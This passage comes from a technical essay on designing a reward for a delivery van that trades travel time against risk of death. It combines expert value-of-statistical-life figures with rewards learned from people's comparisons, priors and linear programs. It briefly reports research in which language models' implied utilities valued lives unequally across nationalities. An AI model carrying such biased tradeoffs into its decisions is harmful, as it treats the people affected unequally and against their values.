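so a crash returns −90 or less. More answers of this kind home in on the indifference point. For the van, suppose r could be anything from 1 to a billion, a range of about 30 doublings. Each answer can rule out half of the remaining doublings, so five error-free answers are enough to find r to within a factor of two.

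### How people judge very small risks

The weakness of gambles is that respondents have to understand a number like one in a million. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky offered people a choice between losing 5 Israeli pounds for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. The expected loss is the same, but 83% chose the certain loss. When the amounts were gains, 72% chose the gamble. Both results make sense if people treat a chance of one in a thousand as larger than it is.

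Tversky and Kahneman later fitted a curve to such choices in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). On this curve, people weight a 1% chance of a loss about as heavily as they should weight a 4% chance. The gambles in the study went no lower than 1%, so extending the curve further is only illustrative. If it held at one in a million, people would weight that risk 72 times too heavily, and a respondent with a true r of 40 million would answer as if it were 2.9 billion.

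People make a different mistake in surveys about safety. Hammitt and Graham reviewed such surveys in *Willingness to Pay for Health Protection* (1999) and found that the amount people said they would pay rose much less than in proportion to the risk removed. Someone who would pay 120 dollars to remove a one in 100,000 risk of death, and the same amount to remove a two in 100,000 risk, values a statistical life at 12 million dollars in the first answer and 6 million in the second, so the weight depends on which question the designer asks.

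Corso, Hammitt and Graham found in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction* (2001) that payments came much closer to being proportional to the risk reduction when respondents saw the risk as a few marked dots in a large field. A designer can also remove the probability by asking about the whole fleet, comparing one death with a million trips that each take 40 minutes longer. Under a linear reward, this question is equivalent to the gamble on a single trip, but people may answer the two differently.

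Another option is to link several questions with larger probabilities. Suppose someone considers a one-in-a-thousand chance of a broken wrist as bad as losing 80 minutes, and a certain broken wrist as bad as a one-in-500 chance of death. Then

broken wrist = 1,000 × 80 = 80,000 minutes

death = 500 × 80,000 = 40 million minutes

Neither question involves a risk smaller than one in a thousand, but errors in the answers multiply. If both answers are too high by a factor of two, the ratio is too high by a factor of four.

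### Tradeoffs implied by language models

A language model can answer thousands of comparisons without getting tired, so it is an attractive substitute for people. In the EARS experiments with the detailed description, Gemini 3 only had to apply ratios stated in the text. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried a more realistic description, which asked for balance but gave no numbers, so the model had to supply the tradeoffs itself. The scores barely changed on several targets: 0.74 against 0.71 on the second pandemic target, and 0.85 against 0.84 and 0.89 against 0.95 on the two insulin targets. The model's own tradeoffs may have been close to the right ones, or the scores may be insensitive to the ratios, as they certainly are for the penalty on death.

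Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked directly at the tradeoffs that models' answers imply. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They put each pair to a model 20 times, ten in each order. Then they fitted a model similar to Bradley–Terry's, in which every outcome x has an average utility μ and a spread σ:

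P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92% of choices that the researchers had kept out of the fit, against 50% for random answers. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of gambles came closer to the expected utility of their outcomes in more capable models. Their example is a 50% chance of 100 dollars, though, and that says little about risks of one in a million.

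If the outcomes include different numbers of lives saved in different countries, the numbers with equal utility give an exchange rate between those lives. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* repeats the best-known result, that GPT-4o's answers valued the lives of Nigerians at roughly 20 times those of Americans. A reward needs tradeoff ratios of this kind, but hardly anybody would defend using this one. A model's answers can fit a utility function very well and still express values that the people affected would reject.

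The ratios a designer gets may also depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. In a forum discussion, *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, a commenter quotes Mazeika as saying that letting models reason first brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. The commenter concludes that the whole effect disappears in reasoning models, which is a stronger claim than Mazeika's.

Wording also has large effects. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) gave four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save several. It compared an earlier study's prompt with three others that corrected for possible confusions, and found effects of 69 to 100 percentage points. The paper concludes that no wording gives privileged access to what a model really prefers. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), translating 18 dilemmas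 into English shifted the average choice probability by about 0.20 and reversed two to six choices in each of eight models.

Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders, but this doesn't remove every such effect. A model that always answers "A", whatever the outcomes are, picks each outcome half the time across the two orders and so looks perfectly indifferent. A designer who took that for real indifference between 60 minutes and a one-in-a-million risk would set r at 60 million.

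*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether the fitted utilities affect anything beyond the choices. Models did ordinary work, such as writing a report on a technical failure, and were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their report was the best. A model that cared about these outcomes should work harder for those with higher utility, but the paper reports a gap between utilities and behaviour. That counts against interpreting exchange rates as a model's goals. It matters less for labelling, where the designer needs good judgements rather than effort.

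When the model is used for labelling, its answers need to match those of the drivers and residents it stands in for. Writing the ratio into the description, as in the detailed descriptions in the EARS experiments, makes a match more likely, but the model is then only applying a ratio that somebody else had to supply.

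## Combining expert figures with a learned reward

The designer of the van's reward may have three incomplete sources. The drivers' 60-minute choices put r, the number of minutes that offset one death, at no more than 60 million. People's comparisons give a weight for hard braking but are less reliable on tiny risks of death. Official prices give an r of 40 million but no weight for hard braking. The designer has to combine these sources into one reward and decide what to do if they disagree.

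The methods differ in how strictly they hold the result to the expert figure. The strictest fixes the ratio and learns only the other weights, while the loosest treats the figure as one more piece of fallible evidence. Most of the techniques come from published work on learning rewards from human feedback. The step that adds an official price can be derived directly from them, usually in a line or two of algebra.

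### Fixing the ratio

If r is 40 million, the weight on a death is 40 million times the weight on a minute. Substituting this into the return merges the two features into one:

return = w_minute × (minutes + 40,000,000 × deaths) + w_brake × hard brakes

A 30-minute trip with a one-in-a-million risk of a death now counts as 70 minutes. The learner fits the remaining weights to people's comparisons as usual, and nobody has to answer a question about death. This needs no new algorithm because the reward is linear.

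Because the ratio can't move, any error in it may end up in the other weights. Suppose people's true r is 20 million and they consider a hard brake as bad as a minute of delay. They will then find a fast trip with a one-in-a-million risk and ten hard brakes exactly as good as a smooth, safe trip that takes 30 minutes longer, since 20 + 10 = 30. A learner with r fixed at 40 million has to explain the same answer as

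40 + 10 × (minutes per hard brake) = 30

and concludes that a hard brake is worth −1 minute. The reward would pay the van to brake hard.

A designer would notice that, but might miss the error if the true r were 35 million. The learner would then weight a hard brake at half a minute, which looks reasonable but is half the true value. The designer can prevent this by using only pairs of trips with the same risk of death when asking about braking. The death term then cancels, so a wrong r doesn't affect the braking weight.

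### Adding the figure to a linear program

A linear program is a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, use one to learn rewards without assuming any particular pattern in people's mistakes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues adapted it for the version of EARS in which the labeller makes no mistakes. With an expert ratio added, the van's program is to find weights such that

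w_dollar = −1

w · (Φ₁ − Φ₂) ≥ ε for each pair where people preferred the first trip

w · (Φ₁ − Φ₂) ≤ −ε for each pair where they preferred the second

w · (Φ₁ − Φ₂) = 0 for each pair they called equal

w_death = 40,000,000 × w_minute

The first line fixes the scale, so every weight is in dollars and the margin ε means that the preferred trip has to be better by at least ε dollars. The last line is the expert figure. It is linear because 40 million is a known number, and it narrows the feasible set the same way an answer of "equally good" would.

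The minus sign in the third line corrects the program that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues print, where the line for pairs in which the second trip wins ends in "≤ ε". With a margin of one dollar, that would accept weights under which the losing trip is up to a dollar better. Swapping the labels "first" and "second" would also change what an answer implies, which it shouldn't. Kim and colleagues correctly define the two cases with opposite signs. The missing sign looks like a misprint, and it doesn't show that the EARS experiments used the wrong inequality.

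Experts who offer a range instead of a single number add two inequalities. For an r between 20 and 60 million, these are

60,000,000 × w_minute ≤ w_death ≤ 20,000,000 × w_minute

The bounds look reversed because both weights are negative.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cap the sum of the absolute weights, and a cap below 12 million would rule out the price of a death. Weights this far apart can also exceed a solver's numerical precision. Counting deaths in millionths solves both problems, since the weight is then −12 dollars and the expert ratio is 40.

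The other danger is that a useless reward can satisfy the program. Kim and colleagues warn that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with every comparison unless the program requires a margin. Fixing the weight on a dollar excludes that reward. But zero weights on both minutes and deaths would still satisfy the expert ratio, because 0 = 40,000,000 × 0. The margin ε excludes those weights too, provided at least one comparison involves only time and risk.

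With a range for r, the program usually has many solutions, and a solver may return any of them. The designer can instead compute the smallest and largest difference between the van's two roads over the whole feasible set. At 30 cents a minute and an r between 20 and 60 million, the one-in-a-million risk costs between 6 and 18 dollars. If the fast road saves 10 minutes, it is worse at every feasible r, and if it saves 60, it is never worse. If it saves 30, the better road depends on r, so the range is too wide to choose between them.

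*Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2019) describes a related method that uses recorded behaviour to check weights a designer proposes, for example for taking hospital patients off mechanical ventilation. The method accepts the weights if the resulting policy performs about as well under them as the recorded behaviour did, and if the records allow a confident estimate of that performance. Otherwise, it finds the closest weights that meet both conditions. In a test on a two-dimensional map, a loose threshold for similarity accepted half of the candidate weights, and a strict one accepted only the weights that had produced the behaviour.

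Prasad and colleagues argue that if a proposed reward leads to behaviour far from what experts have done, the designer has probably left something out. That presumption is sensible for doctors, who see many of the results of their decisions, but much weaker for the van. If the drivers underestimate the risk of death, the method could move a good official price towards their mistake.

### A prior over the ratio

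Under a range of 20 to 60 million, 59 million is acceptable and 61 million is impossible, which is rarely what an expert means. A prior, a probability distribution over the weights before the learner has any data, can instead make values gradually less likely the further they are from the expert's figure.

For the van, suppose r has a log-normal prior, meaning that the logarithm of r follows a bell curve. Let the median be 40 million and the spread a factor of two. The prior then puts about 68% of its probability between 20 and 80 million, and about 95% between 10 and 160 million. The recorded 60-minute choices cut off everything above 60 million. Before the cut, 72.1% of the probability lies below 60 million and 2.3% below 10 million. The probability that r is above 10 million is therefore

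(72.1 − 2.3) / 72.1 = 0.97

If the fast road saves 10 minutes, there is about a 97% probability that the van should take the slow road. The drivers' choices alone did not settle which road it should take.

But nearly all of the 97% comes from the expert figure. The prior gave 97.7% before the learner saw any trips, and the records lowered it slightly. The records mainly shift the middle of the distribution, lowering the median from 40 to 31 million.

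To act on this distribution, the agent can maximise the return averaged over all the possible weights. Because the return is linear in the weights, this is the same as using the average weights. For a single reward only the ratios between weights matter, but an average over several rewards also depends on which weight the designer holds constant. Fixing the weight on a minute and averaging the weight on a death gives an r of about 32 million, while fixing the weight on a death and averaging the weight on a minute gives about 25 million. Money is a good choice for the constant weight, because most of the other prices are already in dollars.

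*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) comes close to this by combining a hand-written reward with rewards learned from demonstrations. It keeps a probability distribution over the weights that combine these rewards and updates it from people's comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model. In one test, an agent on a small grid had to use a fire extinguisher and escort six lost people to safety. The hand-written reward covered only the extinguisher. The agent learned the value of helping people from 50 demonstrations, and 25 comparisons made by a program then set the balance between the two goals. After about 10 comparisons, the agent consistently saved everyone, though it spent less time at the extinguisher.

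Peschl and colleagues start from a uniform prior over the reward weights. A designer could centre the prior on an expert figure instead, but the figure and the learned reward would be in different units. A reward learned from demonstrations has an arbitrary scale, so Peschl and colleagues divide it by the return of an agent that imitates the demonstrator. A weight of 1 then refers to one demonstration's worth of helping people, so an official price per life saved can't be applied to it directly. Expert figures are much easier to use when every term in the reward is a measured outcome multiplied by a weight.

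### Errors that more data can't correct

A prior usually matters less as data accumulate. For some errors in an expert figure, this never happens.

Let v be a direction in weight space along which the recorded trips don't differ. That is, v · (Φ₁ − Φ₂) = 0 for every pair of trips in the data. Moving the weights by any amount t in this direction leaves every difference in return unchanged:

(w + tv) · (Φ₁ − Φ₂) = w · (Φ₁ − Φ₂)

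The Bradley–Terry model and the linear inequalities both depend only on these differences, so the data D are equally probable for every t. Write s for the part of the weights that does affect the differences. Bayes' rule gives

P(t | s, D) = P(D | s) × P(t | s) / P(D | s) = P(t | s)

The posterior along v (the distribution after the learner has seen the data) equals the prior, however large the data set is. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) states the same result for statistical models in general.

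Suppose, for example, that a minute is really worth 30 cents and a litre of fuel one dollar on the trips that always burn a litre every ten minutes. The combined cost in the records is then 40 cents a minute. If the designer fixes fuel at two dollars a litre on an expert's advice, the learned value of a minute will be 20 cents. More trips like these would not expose the error, because they fit both sets of values equally well. But for an electric van, which burns no fuel, the high fuel price would no longer offset the low value of time, and the reward would undervalue each minute by a third.

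Data can still have an indirect effect if the prior links the two parts of the weights. Suppose the designer describes the two prices with independent bell curves, one centred on 30 cents a minute with a spread of 10 cents, the other on one dollar a litre with a spread of one dollar. The expected total for a minute and a tenth of a litre is 40 cents, but the records show 60. The two costs are equally uncertain, so the learner splits the extra 20 cents equally and ends up with 40 cents a minute and two dollars a litre. The fuel price has doubled although no trip varied fuel separately from time, because the prior alone determined the split. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, also show that data can be informative about a parameter the data don't identify, when the prior links it to one they do.

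The drivers' 60-minute choices are a milder case, since they rule out some values. Economists call the model partially identified, because even perfect data would narrow the parameter only to a set of values, not to a single one. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) notes that the data provide no information within that set. The true r could be 5 million, but the van's prior leaves a probability of only 0.2% for values that low, and observing a million more drivers who accept the risk for 60 minutes would not change that probability.

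*Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows how this can mislead a reader. With a lot of data, the range that holds 95% of the posterior can exclude values that are fully consistent with the data. For the van, the middle 95% runs from about 9 to 58 million, while the records allow everything up to 60 million. Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting the set of values that the data allow, along with the prior within that set. A designer following this advice would state that the records put r below 60 million and that the official price is the reason for expecting it to be above 9 million.

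### Treating the figure as evidence

People write rewards with particular situations in mind and may not consider others. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine Alice, who trains a robot to reach a target over grass and dirt. Her reward doesn't account for lava because she never expected any. A robot that follows the reward literally may therefore drive into lava.

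They treat the written weights as evidence about the true ones. Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that is good, by her true reward, in the training environment:

P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true return of the resulting behaviour in training)

The number β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. In one approximation, it acts as the number of imaginary demonstrations. The robot computes how it would behave in training under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times.

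There was no lava in training, so every weight on lava leads to the same training behaviour, and the posterior does not narrow that weight down. The lava weight is again an uncorrectable direction, but here the uncertainty helps, because the robot can treat Alice's reward as uninformative about lava. In simulated worlds where 5% of the test squares were lava, robots that planned for the worst plausible weights entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally.

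An official price can be read in the same way. Suppose an agency uses its price of 12 million dollars per death to decide on three road projects, which would cost 5, 9 and 20 million dollars for each death they prevent. With any price between 9 and 20 million, the agency would approve the first two and reject the third. If the price was meant only to produce good decisions on these projects, it is evidence only for that range. At 30 cents a minute, the range corresponds to an r between 30 and 67 million, and the drivers' choices lower the upper end to 60 million.

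That reading suits a designer who adjusts weights until the behaviour looks right. It suits an agency less well, because the agency calculated its price from wages and never tuned it to a list of projects. A more natural model treats the figure as a measurement:

log(expert figure) = log(true r) + error

If the learner has no other information about r and the errors follow a bell curve, this produces the same log-normal prior. The prior and the measurement are then the same method, except that the designer has to state what the error consists of when using the measurement model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their error model leaves out systematic bias. That omission matters for official prices, because an agency that relies on the wrong kind of study will make the same error every year.

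*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the written reward as a random approximation to the true one. It assumes that, for a given true reward, the approximation is independent of the agent's environment. A national price roughly meets this condition, but a figure the firm derived from accidents on the van's own roads might not, because one unlucky year could distort both the figure and the estimates of risk.

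Many kinds of evidence fit into one formula. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe each piece of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, where each option leads to some behaviour by the robot. A person is more likely to choose an option if it leads to a higher return:

P(choice | reward) ∝ exp(β × return of the resulting behaviour)

In a comparison, the options are the two trips. In a demonstration, they are all the trips the person could have made, and for a written reward they are all the rewards the person could have written. The learner multiplies these probabilities by the prior to get the posterior. In the limit of infinite β, the person always picks the best option, and each choice becomes an inequality on the weights. The strict linear program is therefore a limiting case of the soft method.

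Jeon and colleagues warn that inferring a reward from a choice can go wrong when nobody observes the set of options. This applies to official prices too. If an agency's rules allowed only values between 5 and 13 million dollars, its choice of 12 million is poor evidence against 20 million.

The designer also needs a β for each source. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, estimate a person's reliability together with the weights. In their simulations, the errors were on average about a hundred times smaller than when inference used wrong assumptions about the person's expertise and preferences. A designer can estimate reliability this way for drivers, who make many choices, but not for a single expert figure. The designer has to judge that figure's reliability from how the experts obtained it.

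### When the drivers contradict the figure

Suppose the records also contain drivers who accepted the one-in-a-million risk to save only 10 minutes. If they chose competently and knew the risk, r is at most 10 million, which contradicts the official 40 million.

The strict program has no solution. If a minute costs c dollars, the fast road saves 10c dollars of time and adds 40c dollars of risk. The drivers' choice requires

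10c − 40c ≥ ε

and no positive c can satisfy that. A designer can add slack, as Kim and colleagues do, by letting the chosen trip fall short by a limited amount. At 30 cents a minute, each of these choices needs 9 dollars of slack. This is a useful measure of the conflict, since it shows how large a mistake the drivers must have made if the official price is right.

Fixing the ratio hides the conflict instead. With r held at 40 million, the 60-minute choices look right by 20 minutes and the 10-minute choices look wrong by 30. If there are equally many of each, the Bradley–Terry model fits best with weights of zero, which would mean that the drivers choose at random. The table compares the methods using the earlier log-normal prior. The last two rows also use the earlier scale of ten minutes to one unit of return.

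| Method | Result when drivers also accept the risk for 10 minutes |
|---|---|
| Ratio fixed at 40 million | r stays at 40 million, and the drivers seem to choose at random |
| Linear program, exact ratio | No solution |
| Linear program, range of 20 to 60 million | No solution |
| Prior, each choice a strict limit | r is below 10 million, with a median of 8 million |
| Prior, Bradley–Terry model, one 10-minute choice | Median of 19 million |
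| Prior, Bradley–Terry model, ten 10-minute choices | Median of 7 million |

The Bradley–Terry model's estimate falls between the official price and the price implied by drivers' choices only when there are few data. Ten drivers are enough to outweigh the official price because the model treats their choices as independent evidence. If all ten share one false belief about the risk, their choices provide little more information than one driver's would.

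*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) explains what goes wrong when two sources conflict because the learner has misunderstood one of them. Multiplying the probabilities that the two sources give each reward is correct if the learner's models of both sources are right. If one model is confidently wrong, every possible reward is very improbable according to at least one source. The learner then scales up the tiny products until they add up to 1, and the result is likely to be meaningless.

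They suggest spreading the probability more widely, over the two tradeoff ratios that the sources imply and every ratio in between. Their example is an assistant booking a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest one but has usually bought the cheapest. The options are 1 dollar for nine hours, 2 dollars for five, 6 dollars for two and 9 dollars for one. The 2-dollar flight is best if an hour is worth between 25 cents and 1.33 dollars, and the 6-dollar flight is best if it is worth between 1.33 and 3 dollars. An assistant that considers only Alice's words and her past purchases would miss both of these flights. One that also considers the ratios in between would find that it should ask her.

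For the van, this means keeping every r from 10 to 40 million. Across that range, the slow road is better if the fast road saves less than 10 minutes, and the fast road is better if it saves more than 40. Only trips in between need a further decision. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested their algorithm only in a simple artificial environment, but the general advice to widen the distribution when good sources disagree doesn't depend on that test.

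The conflict is also a reason to find out which assumption is false. If the drivers believed the risk was one in ten million, accepting it for 10 minutes implies only that r is at most 100 million, and the contradiction disappears. If they knew and understood the official risk, their choices are evidence that the official price is too high for them.

### Counting the same harm twice

Sources can also overlap. Suppose the designer learns from the comparisons of a courier who rides in the van that a hard brake is as bad as a minute of delay, which costs 30 cents. The courier dislikes hard braking partly because it is unpleasant and partly because it feels as if the van might crash. If the designer then adds the official price of a death to the same reward, the reward counts the danger of a crash twice.

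For example, suppose each hard brake carries a one-in-100-million risk of a death, and the courier knows this. At 12 million dollars per death, the risk costs 12 cents, so discomfort accounts for the other 18. A reward that subtracts 30 cents for the brake and another 12 cents for the risk subtracts 42 cents in total, 40% too much. The van would lose too much time avoiding hard brakes.

The order of the steps decides whether this happens. In the example, the designer learned the braking weight first and added the expert figure afterwards. If the figure is already in the reward when the learner fits the other weights, and the description of each trip includes its risk of death, the learner has to solve

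braking weight − 0.12 = −0.30

and finds −0.18 dollars, which is the discomfort alone. The designer can also remove the danger from the question, by telling the courier that both trips are equally safe and asking only about comfort.

Joint fitting removes the courier's fear from the discomfort weight only to the extent that the fear is accurate. If the real risk is a tenth of what the courier imagines, the learner subtracts 1.2 cents instead of 12 and puts discomfort at 28.8 cents, of which 10.8 are exaggerated fear. Whether a van should respect that fear is a question about values, but the designer should at least know that the weight includes it.

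Double counting can also occur with rewards learned from demonstrations, where it is harder to see. Peschl and colleagues avoided it because their demonstrator cared only about saving people, so the learned reward didn't cover the fire extinguisher and adding the hand-written reward didn't count anything twice. Human drivers would care about time, comfort and danger, so a reward learned from their trips would already include a weight for danger. Adding the official weight would make the van more cautious than either the drivers or the agency intended.

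Evidence can also be counted twice. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines rewards that a designer has written for separate environments. It assumes that these rewards are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the true reward, an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. Suppose three agencies each estimate r at 40 million, with a spread of a factor of two. If their errors are independent, combining the estimates narrows the spread to a factor of 1.5 and lowers the probability that r is below 10 million from 2.3% to 0.03%. If all three took their figure from the same wage studies, the second and third estimates add no evidence, and the probability should stay at 2.3%.

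## Whether expert figures measure the right tradeoff

Agencies that base their price of a death on the same wage studies repeat any mistakes in those studies. Even an accurate price can be wrong for the van if it measures a different tradeoff. Workers who take dangerous jobs choose the risk in exchange for higher pay, but a pedestrian beside the fast road bears the risk and saves no time.

### Prices inferred from wages

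A wage study infers a tradeoff from behaviour, so it needs the same assumptions as a learner that watches drivers. The workers who accepted an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death for 1,200 dollars valued a statistical life at 12 million dollars only if they knew the risk. If they believed it was half as large, they valued a statistical life at 24 million.

The economist also doesn't know which other jobs the workers could have taken. *Job Amenities and Earnings Inequality* identifies this as a persistent obstacle, because researchers can't pick out workers who had similar offers and chose differently. Sullivan and To (2013), in *Job Dispersion and Compensating Wage Differentials*, argue that the estimates are biased because some jobs are better than others overall. Suppose workers would need 1,200 dollars to accept the extra risk, but the safer employers pay 600 dollars above the going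 rate. The dangerous job then pays only 600 dollars more, and the economist infers 6 million dollars.

Economists can remove some of the bias by following the same workers as they change jobs, since a worker's unrecorded skills mostly stay the same. Lavetti (2023) reports in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* that this reduced the bias from skills but drew attention to other biases, and that doubts remain about the estimates' credibility.

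Wage data nevertheless cover far more people and risks than the van's records, and Banzhaf (2022), in *The Value of Statistical Life*, adds that they combine reliable pay records with objective accident rates. Surveys, which tell respondents the risk, provide a partial check. In *Sources and characteristics of meta-data on VSL*, a chapter of a 2025 OECD report, estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) published since 2009 average 7.3 million dollars in surveys and 6.5 million in studies of behaviour. The two methods have different weaknesses, so this agreement is evidence that the averages aren't wildly wrong, unless selective publication has raised both.

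### How far the estimates differ

Individual estimates vary far more than the averages. After removing extreme values, the OECD finds a mean of $7.8 million and a standard deviation of $9.0 million across nearly 4,000 estimates. In the recent surveys, extreme values make up only 1.4% of the estimates, but including them would raise the mean from $7.3 million to $60 million.

Meta-analyses, which combine many studies statistically, also disagree. Banzhaf found that their average values for the United States ranged from $4.3 million to $13.8 million, depending on which studies they included and how they corrected for poor methods. He combined several of them by giving each a weight and drawing repeatedly from their distributions. The table converts his results and some others into the van's units, at 30 cents a minute. The figures are in different years' dollars, so small differences mean little.

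| Estimate | Millions of dollars per death | Millions of minutes per death |
|---|---|---|
| Mrozek and Taylor, best practice | 1.5 to 2.5 | 5 to 8 |
| Banzhaf, central value | 8.0 | 27 |
| Banzhaf, 90% interval | 2.4 to 14.0 | 8 to 47 |
| OECD, recommended for the United States | 8.5 | 28 |
| US Environmental Protection Agency, central value | 11.2 | 37 |
| US Environmental Protection Agency, 90% interval | 1.8 to 26.9 | 6 to 90 |
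| The van's reward | 12.0 | 40 |

The lowest figures come from *What Determines the Value of Life?*, in which Mrozek and Taylor (2002) estimated what past wage studies would have found with better methods. Banzhaf reports that their result, in 2019 dollars, is $3.7 million when a study uses one US agency's accident statistics and $6.5 million when it uses another's.

The van's 12 million is within Banzhaf's interval but well above his central value. In his comparison, US agencies each use about 11 million, so they agree more closely with each other than the studies do. That agreement shouldn't reassure a designer much, because the Environmental Protection Agency bases its figure on studies published between 1974 and 1991, and the Department of Transportation averages only nine studies.

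Selective publication could make all these figures too high. Suppose the true value is 4 million dollars and many studies estimate it with a standard error of 4 million. If journals publish only estimates significantly above zero, every published estimate exceeds 7.8 million, and they average about 10 million. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012), in *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?*, found that correcting for selective publication lowers the average from wage studies by 70–80%. The same correction would reduce the van's price to between 2.4 and 3.6 million dollars, or 8 to 12 million minutes per death. That price would be largely consistent with drivers accepting the one-in-a-million risk to save 10 minutes.

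The size of the correction is disputed. Another chapter of the report, the OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates*, cites a 90% reduction for surveys but questions the tests, which assume that a study's estimate is unrelated to its standard error. Surveys often use methods that rule out negative payments, which can make the results lopsided even if researchers publish everything. *The Role of Publication Selection Bias* finds that wage studies using newer, more accurate US data on workplace deaths give higher corrected values than older studies do.

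The OECD applied no correction and knew of no official guidance that recommends one. Its caution about the tests is reasonable, but leaving the figures uncorrected amounts to assuming that the bias is zero. Nobody has shown that it is, and both corrections would lower the figures.

### Large risks need a different price

The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks. In recent surveys that ask people to choose between options, the median change in risk was 1 in 10,000 a year. A linear reward applies the same price per unit of risk to every level of risk, up to certain death.

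A simple model shows where this breaks down. Suppose someone has 2 million dollars, including future earnings. Their utility is 0 if they die, and otherwise

utility = 6 + log(wealth / 2 million)

To remove a risk p of death, the most they would pay is

2,000,000 × (1 − e^(−6p))

and the least they would accept for bearing it is

2,000,000 × (e^(6p/(1−p)) − 1)

Both are about 12 dollars for a one-in-a-million risk, so this person's value of a statistical life is 12 million dollars.

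| Risk of death | 12 million × risk | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $12 | $12 | $12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| 1 in 100 | $120,000 | $116,000 | $125,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.2 million | $0.9 million | $1.9 million |
| 1 in 2 | $6 million | $1.9 million | $805 million |
| Certain | $12 million | $2.0 million | No amount |

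The objection matters little for ordinary route choices. A driver who takes the fast road 10,000 times in a career runs a total risk of about 1%, and at that level the linear price is still within about 4% of both what a person would pay to avoid the risk and what they would demand to accept it. But the linear price would be badly wrong in an emergency where one pedestrian has an even chance of dying. The pedestrian can't pay more than their whole wealth to avoid the risk, but might refuse to accept it even for hundreds of millions of dollars. The choice of which amount to use in the reward depends on whether the pedestrian has a right to be safe, which can't be determined from wage studies.

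An agent that sets national policy can also move beyond small risks. OHE's *Two numbers, one decision*, on the health costs of climate change, notes that large numbers of deaths stretch the conditions of the original studies. The same concern applies to the agent that sets lockdown rules. If a pandemic adds a 1% risk of death for each of 10 million people, then at the linear price, removing that risk is worth 1.2 trillion dollars, or 120,000 dollars per person. One person might raise that by selling a house, but the people of a country can't all raise it by selling houses to each other.

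### When prices don't add up

A reward that adds up money values also does not account for how losses are spread. Suppose a firm with 1,000 vans can choose between two braking systems. With the first, the firm is certain to lose one van each year, at a cost of 40,000 dollars. The second has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a fault that destroys the whole fleet, at a cost of 40 million dollars. Both systems have an expected cost of 40,000 dollars a year, so they get the same expected reward, although the second could bankrupt the firm.

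The designer can fix this by adding the missing outcome. If bankruptcy would cost the workers and customers another 50 million dollars, the second system has an extra expected cost of 50,000 dollars a year. A dislike of large disasters is harder to include. Someone may consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 deaths worse than one certain death, and no fixed price per death can express that preference.

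Outcomes can also affect each other's value. Knox and colleagues give the example of a trip that counts as a success only if the car arrives without a collision. Suppose the reward is the sum of *a* for arriving and *b* for avoiding a collision. A parked car avoids a collision but should earn 0, so *b* = 0. A car that arrives after a collision should also earn 0, so *a* = 0, and a successful trip then earns 0 as well.

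Expert prices can fail in the same way even if each one is right. A minute is worth 30 cents on a normal delivery, but far more if the van is taking an injured passenger to hospital. The designer can keep the reward linear by adding a separate feature for minutes with an injured person on board, but that feature needs its own price, which can't be derived from the price of an ordinary minute or the price of the injury.

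### What an insurer pays and what people lose

Suppose the van seriously injures a cyclist, a loss priced at 1.26 million dollars. The reward should include that full amount, but an insurer may pay much less. If a court holds the firm only 40% responsible, the firm owes 504,000 dollars. If its policy has a limit of 300,000 dollars, the insurer pays only that. If one in four injured cyclists also never makes a claim, the insurer's average payment falls to 225,000 dollars, or 18% of the loss.

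The firm may itself have to pay the amount above the limit, but the insurer's records don't include that payment. Claims are still a good source for repair bills, where the insurer's payment is close to the actual loss.

Dividing payments by fault makes sense in law because it gives both the firm and the cyclist a reason to be careful. But the injury is just as bad if the cyclist caused the crash. If the reward weights each injury by the firm's share of the blame, the van will take less care around people who break traffic rules, such as children who run into the road.

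Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, want to judge whether an autonomous vehicle acted acceptably with a formula that courts use in negligence cases. The vehicle should have taken a precaution if

burden of the precaution < probability of harm × loss

One proposal is to fill a table of losses using insurance or court payouts, but its example uses a safety organisation's average economic costs: $1,869,000 for a death, $162,000 for a serious injury and $7,100 for a case without injury.

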